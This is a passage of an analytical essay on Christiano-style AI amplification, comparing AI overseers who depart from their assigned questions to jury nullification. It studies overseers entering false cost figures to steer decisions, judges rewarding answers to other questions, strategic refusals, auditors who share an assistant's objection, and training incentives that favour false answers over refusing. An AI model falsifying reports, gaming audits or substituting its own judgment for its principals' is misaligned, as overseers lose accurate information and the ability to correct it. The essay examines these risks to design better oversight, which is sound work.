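Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that the summary Armstrong had relied on left out corrigibility, the central idea of Christiano's scheme. Here it means trying to help the user while keeping the user in control. The assistants would learn this attitude from the human and keep it through each round of distillation, rather than pursue a set of values, whether their own or the overseer's.

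An overseer who secretly steers his successors is taking control away from them, so he is not the kind of overseer the scheme needs. Dai accepted that the scheme depends on the human trying to be corrigible. It would fail with a religious fanatic or with someone who guesses what the user values and acts on the guess without leaving the user in charge. The second description fits the well-meaning overseer who reports a false cost to protect the poorest districts.

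Dai's reply therefore answers the objection by assuming something about the overseer, much as courts rely on the juror's oath. The requirement is reasonable, but it is not evidence that people will meet it. Dai also warned that corrigibility might be as hard to learn as values, and that its apparent simplicity "may well be a mirage".

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives Christiano's side in more detail. It concedes that if one well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on through 100 layers, the last will by default be working from an extremely distorted idea of what the person wanted. Christiano therefore wants assistants to be both well-meaning and very cautious about whether they are really helping. He hopes that the core of this caution is simple enough for people to teach, and that a system with enough of it will try to become more cautious, so that small errors shrink from round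 to round. If either hope is wrong, he would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

The plan also includes audits. Each new model should be stronger than the previous assistant but weaker than the whole team that trains it, so the team can follow its reasoning. Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so the team runs them at random and punishes any subversion severely. The FAQ compares this to tax evasion, which few people would risk, even with a 99% chance of success, if the penalty were harsh enough.

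Audits are good at catching an assistant whose aims differ from its auditors', but they are much less useful when the auditors share its objection. If the whole team thinks it wrong to rank transit plans on cost alone, an auditor who discovers why an assistant gave a false figure may quietly agree with the reason. The rule that assistants should check with the overseer when unsure has a similar gap. Someone acting on conscience often knows what the operator wants and is sure it is wrong, yet Christiano's plan requires her to defer just when she feels most confident.

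The FAQ lists formally defining corrigibility and understanding what goes on inside a model among the main open problems, and describes the agenda as not very close to completion.

### When another answer would be worth more

Even an overseer who only wants to help has to decide what counts as help. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Collman argued that a well-meaning judge of a debate between two AI systems would often reward an answer to a question other than the one assigned.

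Suppose somebody asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice answers 4. Bob ignores the question and describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, with convincing reasons to think it would work. The judge is told to choose the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares mainly about consequences will want to choose whichever does more good. Such a judge has a reason to pick Bob, because a win for him trains the system to volunteer similar plans in future. The plan's value alone is not a reason, since the judge has already read it and can use it whoever wins.

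Collman compares this to people in a burning building asking when to have lunch. "One o'clock" may be the best answer to that question, but hardly anyone would want to reward it.

The argument depends on the system knowing something much more valuable than what the user asked for and being able to prove it. Collman was over 99% confident that the problem exists for ideal debaters whose human judges care about consequences, but only about 70% confident that there was no trivial fix and that developers could not safely ignore it. The change would probably be gradual, with debaters first clarifying the question, then adjusting it and adding to it, and ignoring it only at the end. A user might well find the early steps an improvement.

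One reader objected that if rewarding such answers is bad overall, a rational judge would see this and stick to the question. Collman replied that ignoring the question is sometimes right, and that these cases make the unjustified ones harder to identify. If good systems sometimes ignore the question, doing so is no longer a clear sign of malfunction, and a judge manipulated by a debater looks much like one who made a principled exception. Juries have the same problem, since the law gave the Syracuse acquittals and the Sumner acquittal the same protection.

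Collman postponed discussing amplification because Christiano's plan amplifies a corrigible assistant rather than just a person. But the early rounds imitate people. Suppose an engineer estimating a tunnel's maintenance costs discovers that it will flood in its first winter. Any decent engineer would report this, so a model that imitates decent engineers should learn to report it too. Designers who want a model that never strays from its question would have to train out this behavior, even though they would want it in the person the model imitates.

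Whether the flood warning does harm depends mostly on how the engineer sends it. If she writes that she left the maintenance question unanswered because the flood warning was more urgent, the person above her can act on both facts. If she enters an absurdly high maintenance cost so that nobody builds the tunnel, the person above her learns something false and may never hear about the flood.

### One question, 121 answers

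Suppose the person choosing a transit plan splits the question into three, and assistants keep splitting each part into three until there are four levels below the original question. The system then produces 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 answers, including the answer to the original question.

Suppose also that each answer has a 1% chance of addressing a question other than the assigned one, and that these departures are independent. The chance that none of the 121 answers departs is 0.99^121, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one departure is about 70%. A fifth level would raise the number of answers to 364 and the chance of at least one departure to about 97%.

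The 1% figure is invented. It happens to be at the low end of estimates for deliberate nullification in American criminal trials, but nobody knows whether AI overseers would depart from the assigned question as often as jurors do.

One precaution is to give every question to three overseers and take the majority answer, which triples the work to 363 answers. If the overseers depart independently, the chance that at least two depart on a given question is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Across all 121 questions, the chance that a departure wins at least one vote falls to about 3.5%, assuming the worst case, in which two overseers who depart always give the same replacement answer.

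The calculation changes if the three overseers are copies of one model that object to the same questions. Whenever one answers a different question from the one assigned, they all do, so voting doesn't help.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one departure in the 121 results |
|---|---|
| One overseer, 0.1% departure rate | 11% |
| One overseer, 1% rate | 70% |
| Majority of three, independent | 3.5% |
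| Majority of three, half of departures shared | 46% |
| Majority of three, all departures shared | 70% |

In the fourth row, half of each overseer's departures come from questions that all three object to. Voting removes nearly all the other departures, but the shared half keeps the risk high. Designers would therefore gain more from finding overseers with different objections than from adding copies of the same overseer.

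Christiano's plan includes a step of this kind, which *Paul's research agenda FAQ* calls reliability amplification. It would combine agents that are right perhaps 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. This works when the agents' mistakes are independent. It is less promising when agents answer a different question out of conscience, because developers train their models on similar ideas about harm. The best AI judges of early 2026 made largely different mistakes when they checked whether reports met the requirements in a rubric, but such models might still agree about which requests are wrong.

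### How far a changed answer travels

One assistant's departure from its assigned question need not spoil the final answer. Suppose the cheaper transit plan really costs £900 million and the other £960 million. If an assistant adds £40 million to the cheaper plan's maintenance bill, the total is wrong but the ranking doesn't change. If it adds £70 million, the ranking reverses. Even then, the person at the top may still choose the plan that is really cheaper because it serves more passengers, or may notice that the maintenance figure looks odd.

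Departures also tend to happen far from the top, because 81 of the 121 answers are at the lowest level. Suppose each overseer above has an even chance of passing on the effect of a changed answer. A changed answer at the lowest level must then pass through four overseers, so it affects the final answer one time in 16. With a single overseer per question and a 1% departure rate, the chance that any departure affects the final answer is about 12%, compared with a 70% chance that at least one occurs.

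This protection is easy to lose. The number of questions triples with each level, so if overseers have only an even chance of stopping a changed answer at each step, deeper levels add more risk than shallower ones. Overseers would have to stop more than two-thirds of changed answers at every step to prevent this.

The even chance also fits careless departures better than those made on grounds of conscience. Someone who wants to change the outcome will try to make the change large enough to matter and plausible enough to pass, as Rice's jurors did when they put their valuation one shilling under the limit. An assistant that knew both plans' totals would add £70 million rather than £40 million. So a deliberate departure may be much more likely to affect the top-level answer than an accidental one, even if both happen at the same rate.

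Distillation can then turn occasional departures into a consistent pattern. If overseers depart on 1% of training questions, scattered at random, the new model is trained on about 99 direct answers for every departure on any kind of question, and it should mostly learn to answer directly. But if the same 1% consists of every question about closing bus routes in poor districts, all the training examples for those questions are departures, so the model will probably learn to depart every time it gets one.

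Every copy of the new assistant would then have the habit, and the next round would start from the last row of the table. The habit could also spread to questions the model treats as similar to bus closures, such as clinic closures. Distillation keeps the final answer but not the steps that produced it, so the next overseer would see a confident cost estimate and no sign that anyone had objected.

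*Paul's research agenda FAQ* has a partial answer: imitation mainly gets each new model started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from rewarding models for work the amplified team approves of and questioning them about how they did it. This would probably expose a habit the team disapproved of, but it would reinforce one the team shared.

### Where jurors and overseers differ

A jury that refuses to convict produces a known result, because the defendant goes free. Courts chose that default long ago because they considered a wrongful acquittal a smaller evil than a wrongful conviction, and they protect acquittals for that reason. A cost estimate has no such default. It may stop a good transit plan if it is too high or get a dangerous one built if it is too low, and the assistant may not know which will happen. Designers could create a default by keeping the existing bus service whenever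 an important question goes unanswered, but for some decisions doing nothing is also dangerous.

Juries have a claim to speak for the public that an AI overseer lacks. A jury usually consists of twelve members of the public who have to persuade one another. The claim is often weak, and it was worthless in Mississippi in 1955, when officials kept Black citizens off juries. But when juries in several towns refuse to apply a law, their refusals are some evidence of what the public thinks of it. If a thousand copies of one model refuse a question, their refusals are little more evidence than a single copy's would be, and may mainly reflect the views of the company that trained it.

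An acquittal applies to only one case, whereas an overseer's answer can become training data. This weakens one of the better arguments for tolerating nullification, that a bad acquittal frees one guilty person but leaves the law unchanged. In amplification, every later system could repeat an overseer's bad decision to answer a different question.

Lawmakers have sometimes learned from nullification that a law was bad, as with the Fugitive Slave Act and Prohibition, because acquittals are public and people could count them. Nobody can tell from a false maintenance figure among 121 answers that the question was wrong. The people running an amplification system can learn from their overseers' objections only if the overseers state them. Otherwise they are better placed than lawmakers, since they can ask an overseer what it objected to, rewrite the question the same day and see whether the objection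 goes away.

### Withholding context or explaining the restriction

An overseer that doesn't know what an answer is for can't object to its purpose. Collman thought a version of this would help in debate. If a judge sees only one small step of a long argument, that step may contain the conclusion "ignore the rules" without the reasoning that made it persuasive, and the judge will probably keep following the rules.

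Armstrong gives a strong reason for caution. Whether a task is harmless depends on its circumstances. Killing a pigeon in an overcrowded city is very different from killing the last male passenger pigeon, and an assistant that can't see the circumstances can't tell the two apart. But giving every assistant the full context defeats the purpose of dividing the work, which was to let each one concentrate on its own part.

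Withholding context also works only until someone guesses it. Samuel Corner's jury asked about the excluded excuse while he was still giving evidence, and an AI trained on most of the internet would guess sooner. Even if the overseer never guesses, it may answer differently without the context, as the online raters did when they described features without judging a violation. Withholding context is reasonable for questions whose answer doesn't depend on how it will be used, such as how many buses a depot can hold, but it is a poor choice for questions that involve deciding how much evidence is enough.

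Designers could instead explain the restriction. Mock jurors in Kassin and Sommers's experiment were better at ignoring a recording when they learned it was unreliable than when they learned the police had obtained it illegally. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that models need to understand why their developers want certain behaviour to apply broad principles in new situations. It also warned that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

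Designers could also tell the assistant working on costs that another assistant is studying the poorest districts, and that the person at the top will read both reports. This has to be true, because if the assistant discovers that nobody is studying the districts, it will have good reason to distrust the next explanation. The assistant may also fully understand the restriction and still think it wrong, and it would be better for the designers to find that out in a trial run.

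### Screening overseers

Wei Dai's reply to Armstrong suggests that screening is essential, because the scheme depends on starting with the right kind of person. Collman considered recruiting a judge who follows rules as a matter of principle, nicknamed "Kant 2.0", and found two problems. A skilled debater might argue the judge out of the principle. And if the judge would stick to the rules whatever the consequences, we might not want a powerful system to reason with the judge's values.

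Tests for AI overseers can select for the wrong thing too. Armstrong warned that a search for corrupted assistants rewards those that look uncorrupted, and that it may be easier for a corrupted assistant than an honest one to look like a saint. It is also hard to tell a principled objector from an overseer that reads the evidence differently, as the judges in *Thomas* found with Juror No. 5.

Screening can lower each overseer's departure rate and still raise the risk that the panel departs. Suppose it halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the overseers who pass all object to the same questions. With three of them voting, the chance of at least one departure among the 121 results is about 45%. With three unscreened overseers whose objections are independent, it would be 3.5%. So designers who screen should also check that the overseers they select don't all object to the same questions.

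### Widening the question

Fox's Libel Act is the encouraging precedent for widening the question, because juries convicted more often once they could consider the whole charge, though fear of revolution may also have contributed. In the transit system, the question "which plan costs less?" could become "which plan costs less, and what else should the person choosing know?" An assistant worried about the poorest districts could then state that concern honestly in its answer.

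The risk is that the same concern gets counted many times. Suppose ten assistants work on fares, depots, drivers' hours and so on, each free to weigh whatever they think important, and all ten add a little to the cost of the plan that abandons the poorest districts. The person at the top then sees ten apparently independent figures against the plan, and may add another penalty after reading about the districts. A jury that decides the whole charge avoids this because it delivers only one verdict.

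A separate space for comments, which leaves the cost figure unchanged, would avoid most of this. The space needs some limit, though, because assistants who earn approval for interesting comments may put more and more effort into them, which is the gradual slide Collman described. Limiting the combined length of the answer and comments would make this worse, since every word of comment would leave one less for the answer.

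### Allowing open refusal

When an assistant refuses openly, its objection isn't mistaken for a fact about maintenance costs. Designers who allow only "yes" or "no" rule out such refusals. Collman thought such restrictions would largely prevent judges from rewarding irrelevant answers in practice, but noted that sometimes the only safe reply is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

If every departure in the example became a refusal, the system would receive about 1.2 refusals for each original question, and 70% of original questions would produce at least one. Software could pass most of these to another overseer and keep a record. If very different kinds of overseers refused the same question, a person should probably look at it. Passing a question along until an overseer agrees to answer also has a drawback, because the answer will always come from the overseer who objects least.

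An assistant can also steer the result by refusing to answer. If it lists one plan's faults but refuses to look for the other's, it has influenced the choice without writing anything false. The person combining the answers should treat a refused question as missing information, not as evidence that there was nothing to report.

Whether assistants refuse openly will depend partly on how training scores a refusal. Suppose an accepted answer scores 1, and auditors catch 5% of false answers and score them −10. A false answer scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average. An assistant that only maximizes its score will give a false answer rather than refuse, unless refusing scores more than 0.45. But if refusing scores that much and an honest but wrong answer scores 0, the assistant will also refuse any question it has less than a 45% chance of getting right.

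Harsher penalties ease this problem. With a penalty of −20, a false answer scores slightly below zero on average, so a refusal that scores zero is the better choice. This is an argument for Christiano's severe audits, provided auditors can tell a false answer from an honest mistake. If they punish both equally, assistants will have a reason to refuse all the difficult questions. The scores may also matter less to an assistant that cares about the poorest districts, which might accept the penalty to protect them.

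### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have started to write down when a model may depart from its instructions, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI explained that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

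Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to nullification. It says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's agency by "substituting its own judgment". A model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reconsider, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI wants models to handle instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself the same way.

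OpenAI's models should also flag their disagreements and should not get around a prohibition the way Armstrong's imagined overseer did, by delegating the forbidden work to assistants. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a new section of the Model Spec, under which models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

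OpenAI had already rejected the attitude of the judge who rewards Bob's plan. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a great many people. The company thus recognises that its models, unlike a jury, have no claim to represent the community.

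Anthropic leaves more room for refusal. Its constitution, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, lets Claude decline all or part of a task as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude need not give its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping. It should not hand over deliberately worse work while implying that it is doing its best. This is almost exactly the distinction between open refusal and deliberate substitution. Withholding reasons works better in a conversation than in amplification, where the person above would know that a figure was missing but not what to change about the question. These rules also may not cover an assistant that only estimates costs, since Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit them.

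Microsoft published a 37-page draft code in September 2026 to guide its models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for its future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence. That aim alone doesn't determine whether a model may decline to answer a question it objects to.

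The overseer who objects to ranking transit plans on cost alone would have slightly different options under OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's. OpenAI would want her to give the true costs and mention the poorest districts, or to ask whether cost is all that matters. Anthropic would also allow her to decline, as long as she said so. A false cost figure would break both sets of rules. It would also be hard to reconcile with Microsoft's aim of human control, since the person choosing a plan would be relying on a number the overseer made up.

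It is harder to say how well such rules would hold in a real conflict of conscience. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI admits its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In tests described on OpenAI's alignment blog, later versions of GPT-5, now an old model, scored in the mid-to-high 80s per cent for compliance with the Spec.

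Those failures include ordinary mistakes, and the tests may be harder than routine questions about buses. But if a model failed 15% of the time and only one in ten of those failures came from answering a changed question, it would answer a changed question 1.5% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in the 121 answers would be about 84%.
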